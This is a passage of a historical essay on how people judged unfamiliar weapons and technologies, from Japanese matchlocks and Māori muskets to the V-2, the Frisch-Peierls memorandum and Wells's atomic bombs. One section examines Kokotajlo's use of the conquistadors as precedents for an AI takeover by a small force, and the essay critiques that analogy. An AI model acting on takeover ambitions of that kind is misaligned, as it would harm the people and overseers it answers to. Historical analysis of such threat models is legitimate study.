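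The standard account of how Japan got the matchlock is the *Teppōki*, or "Account of Firearms", which a Zen monk, Nanpo Bunshi, wrote in 1606 about a ship that reached the island of Tanegashima in 1543. The lord of the island commissioned it, and its hero is his father, Tokitaka, so the family had a reason to exaggerate its part. Nanpo was also writing 63 years after the event. But *A Ship Arrived from an Unknown Country on a Fire-Bird Day* (Tsumura, 2024) argues that Nanpo must have used a record from the time, because he gives the date of arrival together with its name in the traditional sixty-day cycle, and in that century the two match only in 1543.

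In the *Teppōki*, Nanpo writes that the weapon's shape "defied comparison with anything else" (translated by Murai, 2002, in *A Reconsideration of the Introduction of Firearms to Japan*). It was two or three feet long, heavy and hollow, with one end closed and a hole in the side for the fire. Two Portuguese traders set up a small white target on a bank. One of them closed one eye and fired, and he hit it every time. The flash was like lightning, the noise was like thunder, and the onlookers covered their ears. Nanpo draws on archery for the rest of his description, comparing the white target to the one archers set inside a larger one.

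Tokitaka saw the gun fired, so he didn't have to rely on anyone's account of it. He bought two at a very high price and had a retainer learn to mix the powder. His smiths spent months copying the guns and got the shape nearly right, but they could not close the end of the barrel. The following year another foreign ship brought a blacksmith who knew how, and after about a year the island had made several dozen guns. Murai also translates a passage in which a storm drives a ship to Izu, far up the coast, where one of Tokitaka's men fires his gun and the local people learn by watching him. Japan's land and transport ministry (MLIT) writes that Japanese gunsmiths were soon making matchlocks by the thousand.

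In 1575, guns helped the warlord Oda Nobunaga win a major battle at Nagashino, Japan. He placed his gunners behind a palisade, and they helped destroy Takeda Katsuyori's army as it attacked. The traditional account has 3,000 guns firing in rotating volleys, but the story of the volleys comes from a later chronicle, and many historians doubt it. Katsuyori's army also had guns, and most Japanese commanders had known the weapon for decades, but he misjudged how effective guns would be in such numbers and from behind a palisade.

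Japan may not be a pure case of first contact. Japanese Wiki Corpus' *Teppoki (鉄炮記)* reports a rival theory, from Takehisa Udagawa and others, that pirates had already brought in primitive firearms. The Mongols had also thrown exploding bombs at Japanese defenders in 1274. Tokitaka's smiths still had to work out the barrel, but this evidence weakens any claim that nobody in Japan had thought of a gunpowder weapon.

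New Zealand is a clearer case of first contact. The best-known Māori account comes from Te Horeta, who was a small boy at Whitianga when James Cook's ship anchored there in November 1769. Europeans did not write down his memories until the early 1850s, more than eighty years later. He recalled that the old people took the strangers for *tupua*, or goblins, because they rowed with their backs to the shore and so seemed to have eyes in the backs of their heads. In his account, some of the goblins carried walking sticks and pointed them at birds in a dead tree. There was thunder and lightning, and a shag fell. The children ran into the forest. After a while the bravest of them came back, picked the bird up and saw that it was dead, but could not tell what had killed it.

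Cook's journal, written at the time, describes an earlier meeting. In October, at what he named Poverty Bay, four Māori men threatened one of his boats, and the coxswain fired two muskets over their heads. The men stopped and looked round at the first shot but ignored the second, and a third shot killed one of them as he raised his spear. A warning shot threatens only people who know what a gun does. These men had heard a loud bang that hurt nobody, so it was reasonable, given the evidence they had, to ignore the next one. They misjudged the effect of a weapon they could see, without having heard or rejected any report about it.

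Māori did not take up guns in large numbers for another forty or fifty years, mainly because few traders came. Even then, the side with guns did not always win. In about 1807 Ngāti Whātua, fighting mostly with traditional weapons, ambushed and defeated a Ngāpuhi force that had a few muskets. The Ngāpuhi leader Hongi Hika survived, sailed to England in 1820 and came home by way of Sydney with several hundred muskets. He used them the next year against tribes that had very few, including those around Te Horeta's home. The fighting of these decades, known as the Musket Wars, may have killed 20,000 people. It eased as the remaining tribes bought guns, and Māori rebuilt their forts with trenches and earth banks that could stop a musket ball.

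### Bullets into water

In 1905, thousands of people in what is now southern Tanzania went into battle trusting a medicine to protect them from bullets, even though guns were well known there. Muskets had been coming inland with the caravan trade for generations, and German troops with rifles had been fighting in the region for over fifteen years.

Kinjikitile Ngwale, a spirit medium, gave out water (*maji* in Swahili) mixed with castor oil and millet, and promised that it would turn German bullets into water. The uprising began in July. The Germans hanged Kinjikitile within weeks, but the medicine kept spreading to peoples who had never fought on the same side. At the end of August, thousands of their fighters attacked the fort at Mahenge, where machine guns cut them down. By 1907 the war had killed at least 75,000 people and perhaps as many as 300,000, most of them in a famine that the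 Germans caused by burning crops. The evidence for what fighters believed comes from German reports written at the time and from interviews by historians in Dar es Salaam in the 1960s with people who were by then very old.

Unfamiliarity cannot explain these deaths. If people misjudged guns because they had never encountered them, and a demonstration corrected the mistake, the people of this region should have been among the least likely to make it. They understood what guns could do but were wrong about how to stop them. Treating the medicine as the unfamiliar technology does not save the theory, because many people believed reports of its astonishing power before they had seen it work, while the sceptic on the beach did the opposite.

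Historians disagree about how literally the fighters took the promise. Some probably drank the medicine to show that they had joined a common cause, and others because their neighbours did. The Boxers in northern China claimed a similar immunity in 1900, even though gunpowder was invented in China. Unlike the man on the beach, people in both places had a strong motive to believe, because guns had already beaten them and they badly wanted an answer.

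### What won the war in Mexico

The beach story makes the gun the thing that settles the fight. In Mexico guns probably mattered less than several other things.

Far Outliers' *Germs and Steel, Not Guns, Aided Early Conquistadors* (2012) reprints the main argument from Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*. The Spaniards had few cannon and no roads to move them on. Their handguns, called harquebuses, needed a barrel support and powder that was hard to keep dry in a humid climate. Spaniards who had one were lucky to fire a single shot before they had to use it as a club. Restall gives more weight to three other factors: epidemic disease, the divisions among native peoples, and the steel sword, which was longer and less brittle than a weapon edged with obsidian. He thinks the expedition would very probably have failed without any one of them.

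The numbers support Restall in playing down handguns. In April 1521 Cortés counted 86 horsemen, 700 foot soldiers with swords and shields, and 118 men with crossbows or harquebuses. At most about one Spaniard in eight therefore carried a handgun, and the true figure must be lower because many of the 118 had crossbows. The case for playing down cannon is weaker. Cortés had eighteen, and in the codex they bring down one barricade with four shots and the next with two. Native allies then fill in the canals with rubble, and horsemen ride across. *Heroics of social climbing cowboys*, a review in Times Higher Education, agrees with Restall about the sword but finds him less convincing when he plays down the rest of the Spanish weaponry.

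According to Kokotajlo (2020), the force at the final assault had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies. Most of those allies hated Mexica rule or feared what would happen if they backed the losing side. Townsend does not count disease as decisive because it hit both sides, but it did not hit them equally. Most Spaniards had probably survived smallpox as children, while Moctezuma's successor died of it in 1520 after about eighty days in power.

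Townsend still treats technology as central, but defines it broadly to include horses, armour, printing and above all ships. In her view, technology kept the allies loyal. Cortés burned villages that resisted, and their warriors could not stop mounted men in the open. Supplies and reinforcements kept arriving by sea, and she points out that towns tended to join the Spanish just after a ship had landed. Many allies left after one bad defeat, and by Cortés's account they returned when news came of another ship with powder and crossbows. Cortés called the brigantines, which were also ships, the key to the war.

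Restall quotes another historian's phrase that the conquest was "a close-run thing", while Townsend thinks it was inevitable that Cortés or some later expedition would win. Both can be right, though they seem to conflict, because the Spaniards could keep sending expeditions until one defeated the Mexica. If each expedition independently had a one in four chance of success, any particular one would probably fail, but the chance that at least one out of ten succeeded would be about 94%.

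If this is right, the warriors on the beach were worrying about the wrong thing. A gun's power is obvious the first time somebody fires it, and people learned to dodge the shots. The Mexica could not have seen from the shore how many more ships Spain could send. Nobody on either side could have foreseen what smallpox would do, because nobody in 1519 knew how it spread or why it spared the Spaniards. The additional ships and smallpox are better examples of non-conception than the gun, and neither was a weapon designed by a clever stranger.

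### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso as precedents

Writers on AI also use these events to discuss how small a force can take power. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) argues that small groups with modest-looking advantages in technology and experience conquered much larger societies within a few years. His third case is Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized key ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. Kokotajlo warns that he is not a historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI, though he calls them "suggestive." In a talk a few months later, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said that he had since read more history and that his overall opinion had not changed.

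An obvious objection is that we can learn little about what small bands can do from one that arrived along with a terrible epidemic. But Cortés had won battles and gained his most important allies before smallpox reached Mexico. It could also be argued that he had already ruled the country for months through a captive Moctezuma, but this relies on Cortés's own story, which Townsend gives good reasons to doubt. In those months Cortés told nobody outside Mexico of his triumph, although he had men who could build a ship to carry the news. The evidence suggests that he arrested Moctezuma in April 1520, when a rival Spanish army landed on the coast and he had nothing left to lose. Until then Cortés was probably a guest. If so, he controlled the city for only weeks before the Mexica drove him out and killed between four and six hundred of his men.

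Pizarro's case is stronger in one way, since he captured the Inca ruler Atahualpa in 1532 with fewer than 200 men. Spaniards who were there wrote that an informant had told Atahualpa the strangers were poor fighters, and he came to meet them with thousands of mostly unarmed attendants. If that is accurate, Atahualpa believed a report that was wrong. Pizarro was also lucky to arrive just after an Inca civil war that an epidemic had probably helped to start.

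The ports Afonso attacked had traded with the Islamic world for centuries, and Malacca defended itself with cannon, so his campaigns are not a case of people facing unfamiliar weapons. He took Malacca in 1511 through better ships, aggression and skilful use of local quarrels. He then failed to take Aden in 1513.

All three also succeeded, which is why Kokotajlo chose them. According to the passage reprinted in Far Outliers, failed Spanish expeditions outnumbered successful ones, and the failures included the early attempts on Yucatan, the campaigns in the northern mountains of Oaxaca, and the journey of Pizarro's half-brother into Amazonia. Nobody seems to have compiled a full list of expeditions with their sizes and results, so Cortés and Pizarro show only that a few hundred people can bring down a state of millions if it is already divided and they find allies inside it.

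### A joke about thunder

Witnesses described guns as a "fire trumpet", a "walking stick" and a shape that "defied comparison", which is good evidence that they had no idea of a gun until they encountered one. Their quick learning is also well documented, at least in Mexico and Japan. Cases of people disbelieving a good report are much harder to find. At Tanegashima and Whitianga, people saw a gun fired before anyone had described one to them, so they had no report to disbelieve. Mexico is the only case here in which someone received a description of guns before seeing one, and he believed it.

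One remark does sound like scepticism. The conquistador Bernal Díaz, writing in the 1560s, has Moctezuma tell Cortés that the tales of his golden palaces are a joke, "as I take the story of your thunders and lightnings." Townsend thinks Díaz was embellishing a speech from Cortés's letters. Even if Moctezuma did say it, he was correctly dismissing the idea that the Spaniards commanded the weather.

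The absence of sceptics from the record is only weak evidence that there were none. An envoy would have had little reason to record that his ruler had laughed at him, and after a defeat anyone who had laughed had good reason to forget it. Sahagún's assistants were sons and grandsons of the Mexica elite, and Townsend suspects that they put the omens into Book 12 because others blamed their families for foreseeing nothing. If she is right, the same motive would have led them to leave out any noble who disbelieved the reports of guns in 1519.

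## Experts judging new weapons and machines

Cases of people disbelieving good evidence are hard to find in the first encounters with guns but easier to find among scientists, partly because scientists wrote down their reasons. Between 1901 and 1945, qualified people judged the aeroplane, the long-range rocket and the atomic bomb without having seen one. Enough of their reasoning survives to show which steps were right or wrong.

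### Newcomb's flying insect

In *Is the Airship Coming?*, a magazine article of September 1901, Newcomb argued that a flying machine's weight grows faster than its wing surface as it gets larger. A machine twice as large in every dimension has eight times the volume, and so eight times the weight, but only four times the wing surface, so each square foot of wing must carry twice the load. A larger engine would not make up the difference, because he reckoned that it would have less than eight times the power. He concluded that the first machine to fly would be the smallest possible one, built by a watchmaker and carrying nothing heavier than an insect. A machine that could carry a man would need "some new metal or some new force".

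The geometry is right, and large machines are harder to get off the ground than small ones, but the rule does not show how large is too large. Lift grows with the square of speed, so the bigger machine can carry its doubled load by flying about 41% faster, if its engine is strong enough. To show that a man was too heavy, Newcomb needed figures for the lift of a wing and the power of an engine of a given weight, and he gave neither. The Wright brothers' 1903 machine weighed about 340 kilograms with its pilot and flew on 12 horsepower.

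Newcomb specified only the metal in detail. He wanted a sheet twenty metres square and a millimetre thick that weighed no more than a ton and was as stiff as a board. Aluminium comes close to the weight but is far too floppy. Newcomb assumed that the stiffness had to come from the material, but the Wrights got it from a braced wooden frame covered with cloth. By the time Newcomb predicted a mechanical insect, people were already gliding, and the engineer Octave Chanute had used muslin wings on wooden frames. In *Chanute Experiments*, he describes dropping such models from a housetop loaded with bricks, then moving on to full-sized gliders that carried people after the German Otto Lilienthal had shown that people could glide.

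Newcomb returned to the subject on 22 October 1903, eight weeks before the Wrights' first powered flight. Futility Closet's *Second Thoughts* (2024) reprints a passage in which he asks how the owner of an aeroplane would stop it. He argued that only speed holds the machine up, so it must fall once it slows down. He considered tilting the wings further upward but dismissed the idea because it would increase the air's resistance. Pilots land in much this way, using the extra resistance to slow down just above the ground. Newcomb's worry had some basis, since Lilienthal had died in a glider crash in 1896, but glider pilots had already made safe landings.

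Newcomb's famous sentence about known materials and forces, quoted in Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight*, rules out only machines for flying *long distances*. The Wrights' best flight on their first day covered 852 feet, so it did not refute him. He was also slow to reconsider, reprinting the argument in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (Newcomb, 1906) more than two years after that flight, though the Wrights did not fly before large crowds until 1908.

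He had not ruled out flight altogether. Today in Science History quotes the same 1903 article, in which he thought it "quite likely" that the new century would discover natural forces to carry people between continents faster than a bird. He had given some probability to a catch-all hypothesis, but only for new physics. The solution was a better arrangement of wood, cloth, wire and a petrol engine, and being open-minded about gravity did not correct his estimate of what these could do.

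Newcomb also anticipated the argument that past surprises make future ones credible. He called it unsound to reason that "We have seen many wonders, therefore nothing is impossible", at least about something people had long sought and never found. He was wrong about the aeroplane but right that past wonders can't show that a particular machine will work. A century of failed attempts couldn't show that it was impossible either.

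### The sixty-ton rocket

Forty years later, a similar assumption about design misled Britain's rocket experts. In November 1939 an anonymous correspondent told the British naval attaché in Oslo that Germany was developing rockets and had an experimental station at Peenemünde, on the Baltic coast. Britain learned little more until the end of 1942, when an agent began to report trials of a long-range rocket near Peenemünde. The War Office asked British specialists whether such a weapon was feasible.

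British rockets burned cordite, a solid propellant also used in guns. A solid charge burns inside the rocket's body, so the whole body has to withstand the pressure. The *Thomas Hawksley Lecture* on British rocketry explains that a designer packs in as much propellant as the strength of the metal tube allows. The specialists generally assumed that the Germans used cordite too. *The Threat From Long-Range Weapons*, a chapter of the British official history, records the estimates that followed.

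| Estimate | Size | Total weight | Warhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| War Office paper, 11 April 1943 | 95 ft long | 9.5 tons | 1.25 tons |
| Official enquiry, 14 May 1943 | 20 ft long, 10 ft wide | 70 tons | up to 10 tons |
| Official enquiry, 28 June 1943 | 38 ft long, 7 ft wide | 60–100 tons | 2–8 tons of explosive |
| The actual rocket (V-2) | 46 ft long | nearly 13 tons | just under 1 ton |

The June dimensions came from aerial photographs of Peenemünde. A cylinder of that size holds about 41 cubic metres, or roughly 65 tons of cordite, so the estimated weight looks reasonable if one assumes cordite was the fuel. The real rocket was narrower and carried about four tons of alcohol and five of liquid oxygen. A pump forced these into a combustion chamber. Only the chamber had to withstand the full pressure, so the tanks could be light.

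Duncan Sandys, a junior minister who was convinced that the rocket existed, headed the enquiry. When a committee of ministers and service chiefs met on 29 June, Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, argued that the rocket probably did not exist. He doubted that the Germans would put so much work into something so unwieldy. Because they had left the objects at Peenemünde uncovered, he suspected a hoax to hide a real project, possibly a flying bomb.

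Cherwell's doubts were more justified than their reputation suggests, since the Germans were not building a sixty-ton rocket and were testing a flying bomb at Peenemünde. But he mistakenly treated the weight as part of the evidence. Agents and photographs indicated that there was a large rocket, while the sixty-ton figure depended mostly on a British calculation about cordite. He should have doubted the calculation when it gave an absurd weight, rather than doubting that the rocket existed.

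R. V. Jones, the physicist in charge of scientific intelligence at the Air Ministry, relied on evidence from Germany. An Air Scientific Intelligence report of 26 June, reproduced in German History in Documents and Images' *Miracle Weapons* (1943), drew on secret agents, prisoners of war and photographs, and concluded that the rocket was real "beyond doubt of 'planting'". In *Scientific Intelligence* (1947), a lecture that the CIA later reprinted, Jones described how he tested the hoax theory. A successful hoax would probably have led the British to bomb Peenemünde, so the Germans would have tried one only if the place was unimportant. He found evidence of its importance in a circular from a minor clerk in the German Air Ministry about how to apply for petrol coupons. The circular listed the experimental stations, apparently in order of importance, with Peenemünde above some that Jones knew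 to be important.

The clerk's petrol circular was good evidence because it was independent of the other reports about rockets, unlike the accounts of a hundred messengers repeating one rumour. The clerk could not have known that the British would read it, and he had no view about rockets to pass on. An elaborate deception might have included false agents' reports and dummy rockets, but it was very unlikely to have included petrol paperwork.

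When the British bombed Peenemünde on 17 August, most of them still had the wrong kind of rocket in mind. On 26 August, Sandys wrote in *Extracts from the report by Duncan Sandys on German long-range rocket development* (1943) that a range of 200 miles was quite possible if the Germans had developed a new fuel with a very high energy content. Like Newcomb, the British thought success depended on a remarkable new substance. The German rocket burned alcohol, an ordinary fuel, and the rocket pioneer Goddard had launched a rocket on petrol and liquid oxygen in 1926.

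Isaac Lubbock, a fuel expert at an oil company, supplied the missing idea. He visited the United States that summer and learned of American work on liquid fuels, and of pumps that could replace the heavy bottles of compressed air that British designers had expected to need. Within days of returning, he sketched a liquid-fuel rocket of the size in the photographs. Ten of a committee's eleven members then agreed that a single-stage rocket could carry a warhead of one to five tons for 200 miles. The eleventh, Alwyn Crow, who directed British rocket development and knew more about cordite rockets than almost anyone, did not accept their figures.

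In October, Cherwell still expected the rocket to prove "a mare's nest". People who believed in the rocket overestimated its weight. In November, a meeting of scientists was still discussing a weapon of 60 to 70 tons, and officials had planned to evacuate 100,000 Londoners based on an estimate of the warhead's weight that was about ten times too high. Before the first rockets fell on England in September 1944, Jones had put the weight at 12 tons with a one-ton warhead, while the rocket experts, by his account, still said 80 tons with a 10-ton warhead.

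Jones thought that the experts had misunderstood their role. To him, a specialist asked about an enemy weapon was another source, a kind of spy on the laws of nature, who could be wrong like any other spy. If the specialist contradicted the rest of the evidence, someone should recheck both. Jones had learned this in 1940, when an authority on radio waves said that the beams Jones believed were guiding German bombers could not bend far enough round the Earth. The objection nearly got the flight that found the beams cancelled. Jones was describing his own successes, though, and Crow might have chosen some cases in which the specialist was right.

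### A bomb of 600 grams

In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, physicists at the University of Birmingham and refugees from Nazi rule, used a few pages of argument to persuade British officials to take an atomic bomb seriously. Reed (2025), in *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, describes how Frisch asked Peierls what would happen in a large piece of pure uranium-235. Peierls had published a suitable formula the year before but had not put numbers into it.

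Physicists already knew that a neutron could split a uranium nucleus and release energy along with more neutrons, which might split more nuclei. There were good reasons to think this chain reaction could not make a bomb, and Frisch and Peierls (1940), in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, accepted them for ordinary uranium, which is 99.3% uranium-238. Collisions slow the neutrons to energies at which uranium-238 absorbs them, and the chain reaction stops. Mixing the uranium with water slows the neutrons below those energies, but each step of the chain then takes about a ten-thousandth of a second. That is slow enough that the uranium would heat up, burst its container and stop reacting after releasing little more energy than an ordinary explosive.

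Both objections depend on the presence of uranium-238. Niels Bohr had argued that when slow neutrons split uranium, they split the rarer form, uranium-235. Frisch and Peierls reasoned that neutrons of any speed would split uranium-235, so a pure sample would react with fast neutrons and need no water to slow them down. Each step of the chain reaction would take a few billionths of a second, so much of the energy would be released before the metal could fly apart.

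They then had to work out how much uranium-235 was needed. A sphere of the metal gains neutrons throughout its volume and loses them through its surface. In a small sphere, too many escape and the reaction fades. As the sphere grows, its volume increases faster than its surface, until at a certain radius the gains equal the losses. The mass of a sphere this size is the critical mass, and anything larger can explode.

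The radius depends on how far a neutron travels before it hits a nucleus, a distance that physicists call the mean free path:

*mean free path = 1 / (nuclei per cubic centimetre × target area of one nucleus)*

A cubic centimetre of metal of density 15 contains about 3.8 × 10²² nuclei. Frisch and Peierls assumed a target area, or cross-section, of 10⁻²³ square centimetres (10 barns), which gives a mean free path of 2.6 centimetres. They also assumed that each split nucleus released 2.3 new neutrons and that neutrons hardly ever bounced off a nucleus without splitting it. On those assumptions, Peierls's formula gives a critical radius of 0.8 times the mean free path, or 2.1 centimetres. A sphere of that radius would weigh about 600 grams.

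Frisch and Peierls calculated that a larger sphere, of 4.7 kilograms, would release energy that *Comparison between historic nuclear explosion yield formulas* (2021) converts to 10,000 tons of high explosive. In the part written for officials, they gave a more cautious estimate of 1,000 tons of dynamite and said that the blast would probably destroy life across the centre of a big city.

The true critical mass is 46 kilograms, about 77 times their figure. *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project & Comparison to Today's ENDF Data* (Chadwick, 2021) traces the error to the cross-section, which is about 1.2 barns for fast neutrons, not the 10 they assumed. With a smaller cross-section, neutrons travel farther before causing fission, and the critical mass grows with the cube of that distance, so correcting this number alone would have given roughly 350 kilograms. Their other assumptions made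 the estimate too high. They assumed that neutrons don't bounce, but neutrons often do, which keeps them inside the metal for longer, and uranium is denser than the 15 grams per cubic centimetre they used.

Historians of physics disagree about how excusable the guess was. *Comments on the Frisch-Peierls Estimate of the Critical Mass* (2024) calls it not unreasonable at the time. *Frisch's likely path to the 2.1 cm critical radius* (2026) calls the cross-section an invention, twenty times larger than the known value. The American physicist Merle Tuve had published measurements that implied a cross-section of about 0.4 barns, but Frisch and Peierls seem not to have known of them. If they had put 0.4 into their formula and changed nothing else, they would have got a critical mass of about nine tons and might well have mistakenly given up.

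Luck therefore helped the memorandum, but its conclusion survived because other people checked the cross-section. Oliphant, the head of their department, passed the memorandum to Henry Tizard, who led a government committee on air warfare, and Tizard had a new committee study it. One member, James Chadwick, who had discovered the neutron, remembered Tuve's result and saw that 10 barns was much too high. He also thought Tuve's value was probably too low, because it was well below the physical size of the nucleus, about 1.7 barns. He had the cross-section measured at Liverpool, with Frisch's help.

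By the summer of 1941 the committee put the critical mass at 9 kilograms, or 43 on pessimistic assumptions, and called the bomb "practicable". This was at least fifteen times the original estimate of 600 grams, but the conclusion did not change, since an aircraft could carry 43 kilograms almost as easily. The increase mattered more for production. Frisch and Peierls had imagined a plant of 100,000 tubes that would separate 100 grams of uranium-235 a day. It would take six days to produce 600 grams and about fifteen months to produce 46 kilograms, which is slow but not hopeless. The method they proposed did not work with the uranium gas they named, but other methods did. Only a critical mass of many tons would have ruled out the project, and the argument for using pure uranium-235 did not depend on an exact figure.

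### Farm Hall, 6 August 1945

On the evening after the bombing of Hiroshima, ten German scientists were staying at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge where British intelligence had hidden microphones. They included Otto Hahn, whose experiments had led to the discovery of fission, and Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist in Germany's uranium project. Few people were better able to imagine an atomic bomb, but German History in Documents and Images' *Transcript of Surreptitiously Taped Conversations among German Nuclear Physicists at Farm Hall* (1945) shows that they at first refused to believe one had been dropped.

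A British officer told Hahn the news shortly before dinner, and Hahn told the others. According to the longer extracts edited by the physicist Jeremy Bernstein for The New York Review of Books, Heisenberg asked whether the report had mentioned uranium. When told it had not, he said the bomb had nothing to do with atoms. He suggested that "some dilettante in America" had fooled the authorities, and later that the bomb was a new kind of chemical explosive. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker also doubted that uranium was involved. Hahn said he had not expected such a bomb for another twenty years.

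Their doubts were about the fuel. Heisenberg could believe that the Americans had ten tons of enriched uranium, but not ten tons of pure uranium-235. Hahn objected that Heisenberg used to say 50 kilograms would be enough. Later that night Heisenberg admitted that he had never worked out the critical mass, because he had never believed that anyone could obtain pure uranium-235.

Heisenberg then tried to work out for Hahn how much uranium-235 a bomb would need, and got about a ton. He reasoned correctly that a large explosion needs some eighty generations of splitting, and estimated the size of the sphere from how far the neutrons would travel in that time. This estimate was too high because many neutrons can escape as long as enough remain to keep the chain reaction going, which is the balance that Frisch and Peierls had calculated. On 14 August Heisenberg gave his colleagues a lecture in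 which he used the right method and arrived at 16 kilograms.

Heisenberg's estimate of a ton was about 22 times too large, which was closer to the truth than the 600-gram estimate that started the British project, which was 77 times too small. But the direction of the error mattered more than its size, because the underestimate led people to do experiments that corrected it, while a belief in tons gave them no reason to look again. Klaus Gottstein, in *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project 1939* (2016), notes that Heisenberg had mentioned values from ten kilograms to several tons on different occasions. He also notes that an anonymous report to German Army Ordnance in 1942 had put the figure between 10 and 100 kilograms, a good estimate that Heisenberg evidently did not rely on.

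The physicists believed that they were far ahead of the Allies, according to Physics Today's *Bomb Apologetics*, so Germany's failure also suggested to them that nobody else had succeeded. Gottstein writes that by 1941 Heisenberg had concluded that a bomb was possible in principle but beyond Germany's means in wartime, and probably beyond its enemies' as well. However, a failed attempt is evidence that a task is difficult only if the attempt was serious, and Karl Wirtz said that Germany had one man working on the problem where the Americans might have had ten thousand.

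At dinner, Heisenberg had said that he did not believe a word of the story, but that it was possible if the Allies had spent all of their £500 million on separating isotopes. The group stopped doubting when they heard the official announcement at nine o'clock, and they were soon discussing how the Americans had done it. Paul Harteck proposed huge numbers of mass spectrographs, machines that sort atoms by weight. The Americans had in fact used enlarged versions of this machine. Harteck could think of this method using existing physics once he accepted that a government would pay for it.

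The transcripts have weaknesses. They are British translations with many cuts, and after nine o'clock the speakers were preparing excuses for their failure. Weizsäcker suggested they had failed because they had not wanted to succeed, and Hahn said he did not believe it. That evening Heisenberg recalled being asked, about a year earlier, whether the Americans could have a uranium bomb, and answering no "with complete conviction". But the next day he recalled telling an SS official in July 1944 that it was absolutely possible. He may have given different people different answers, but people's memories of what they used to think are poor evidence. The remarks at dinner are better evidence because the speakers did not yet have a failure to explain.

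### What expertise contributed

Newcomb, the cordite specialists and Heisenberg all applied sound science to a design or scale of effort of their own choosing. When the result looked absurd, they doubted the machine, because they treated their own way of doing the job as the only way. Clarke would probably have called these failures of nerve, since most of the facts they needed were available, but timidity doesn't describe the error well. Frisch and Peierls, by contrast, took an objection that everyone accepted, asked which detail it depended on, and removed that detail.

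Expertise helped in some of these cases. The people who knew most about wings were already gliding, while Newcomb's expertise was in astronomy. Crow's experience probably did count against him, but it took another expert to explain the pump. Only experts could have written the memorandum or noticed that its figure of 10 barns was wrong. Expert judgement was least reliable when specialists had to guess how a stranger would solve a problem that they had solved in their own way or given up on.

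None of the people who changed their minds had seen the technology itself. An account of how the rocket could work persuaded ten of the eleven rocket experts, and a calculation that others could check persuaded Tizard to act. Signs that the Germans were treating Peenemünde as important convinced Jones before anyone in Britain could explain the rocket. An official broadcast convinced the scientists at Farm Hall. These cases count against the claim that people reject unfamiliar technology until they see it, at least for people with the training to follow the evidence and a reason to examine it.

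We cannot tell from these cases, or from Clarke's collection of errors, how often expert doubt is mistaken. In the article that made him notorious, Newcomb described another dispute. Some years earlier, Congress had paid for a party to go to Texas and try to bring down rain by bombarding the sky with dynamite. Scientists called the attempt absurd, and enthusiasts ridiculed them for it. Although the scientists were right, hardly anyone now cites them as an example.

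## Weapons imagined in fiction

The scientists at Farm Hall at first refused to believe in an atomic bomb, thirty-one years after H. G. Wells had published a novel about a war fought with what he called "atomic bombs". Anyone who had read it could not blame their disbelief on never having heard of such a weapon. A novelist can describe a weapon long before anybody can build it, and faces no penalty if the description is wrong. How much the description helps people judge real weapons depends on which parts are right and whether readers can tell.

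### Wells's atomic bombs

For the atomic energy in *The World Set Free*, Wells (1914) drew on Frederick Soddy's *Interpretation of Radium*, a work of popular science. He dedicated the novel to Soddy's book and acknowledged that long passages came from it. Chemists already knew that radium gives off far more energy than the same weight of coal, but over thousands of years, and nobody knew how to speed up the release. Wells supposed that somebody would find a way. A speaker in the novel promises that uranium and thorium will let a man carry in his hand the energy to light a city for a year.

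The bombs in *Chapter the Second* are lumps of an artificial element called Carolinum. An airman lifts one by its handles and tears off a celluloid stud to let in air, which activates a substance that makes the surface of the metal radioactive. The bomb melts its way into the ground and turns into a small volcano, which erupts for weeks, months or years. Carolinum has a half period of seventeen days, so it gives out half its energy in that time, half of the remainder in the next seventeen, and so on.

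The bomb Wells imagined was a fire that nobody could put out. It would release only about one two-millionth of its energy in its first second, even if the whole lump were active from the start. A real atomic bomb releases nearly all its energy in a single enormous blast, within about a millionth of a second.

The novel's most accurate detail seems to be that the reacting metal releases more of the substance that set it off, which spreads the reaction in a way at least similar to a chain reaction. Wells was also right that aircraft would drop the bombs on cities, that an artificial element could power them (the Nagasaki bomb used plutonium) and that they would leave radioactivity behind. He was wrong about their size, since the Hiroshima bomb weighed more than four tons and no airman could have lifted it. In his story, the disaster also persuades the world's rulers to abolish war.

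H. G. Wells set the war in *The World Set Free* in 1956. In a 1921 preface he called himself "rather a slow prophet" and admitted that the war aeroplane had arrived about twenty years sooner than he had forecast in an earlier book. He blamed this partly on a wish not to shock sceptical readers and partly on a less creditable one to hedge. A date in a novel may therefore be later than the one its author expects. Wells also wrote that the misses in *The World Set Free* far outnumbered the hits.

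### Moonshine

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". He had good evidence from his own laboratory, where two physicists had split lithium atoms the year before by firing protons at them. Each successful hit released much more energy than the proton had carried, but a nucleus repels protons and nearly all of them missed, so the experiment used far more energy than it produced.

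Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist then living in London, had read Wells's novel in 1932. According to the BBC (2015), he thought of a way to overcome the difficulty in September 1933 while watching the traffic lights change in Russell Square. Neutrons have no electric charge, so nuclei do not repel them. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each of those could split another nucleus, and the reaction would supply its own neutrons. Rutherford's accounting was right for protons fired from a machine, but Szilard's reaction would need no machine once it had started. Frisch and Peierls later overcame an accepted objection in much the same way.

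The novel's contribution is less clear. Szilard later wrote that Wells had shown him "what the liberation of atomic energy on a large scale would mean". But the American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* reports that he regarded the story as mere fiction and gave it no credit for inspiring him. Both can be true if Wells taught him the consequences and he worked out the physics himself. Szilard also recalled that he wanted his patent on the chain reaction kept secret because he had read Wells. In the novel, someone solves the problem of releasing atomic energy in 1933, a striking coincidence, but the novel's dates were not careful estimates.

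Szilard did not know which element would work, or whether any would. His patent, filed in 1934 and completed the next year, relied heavily on clusters of neutrons that nobody had observed. One of the reactions he suggested, in beryllium, absorbs energy instead of releasing it. He had mentioned uranium and thorium in a draft claim but took it out. A reader in 1935 could reasonably have thought the scheme very unlikely to work, and knowing Wells's novel should not have changed that opinion much. The discovery of fission at the end of 1938 showed that uranium could work, and Szilard, who had been thinking about chain reactions for five years, was unusually quick to see what it meant.

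### Death rays and radar

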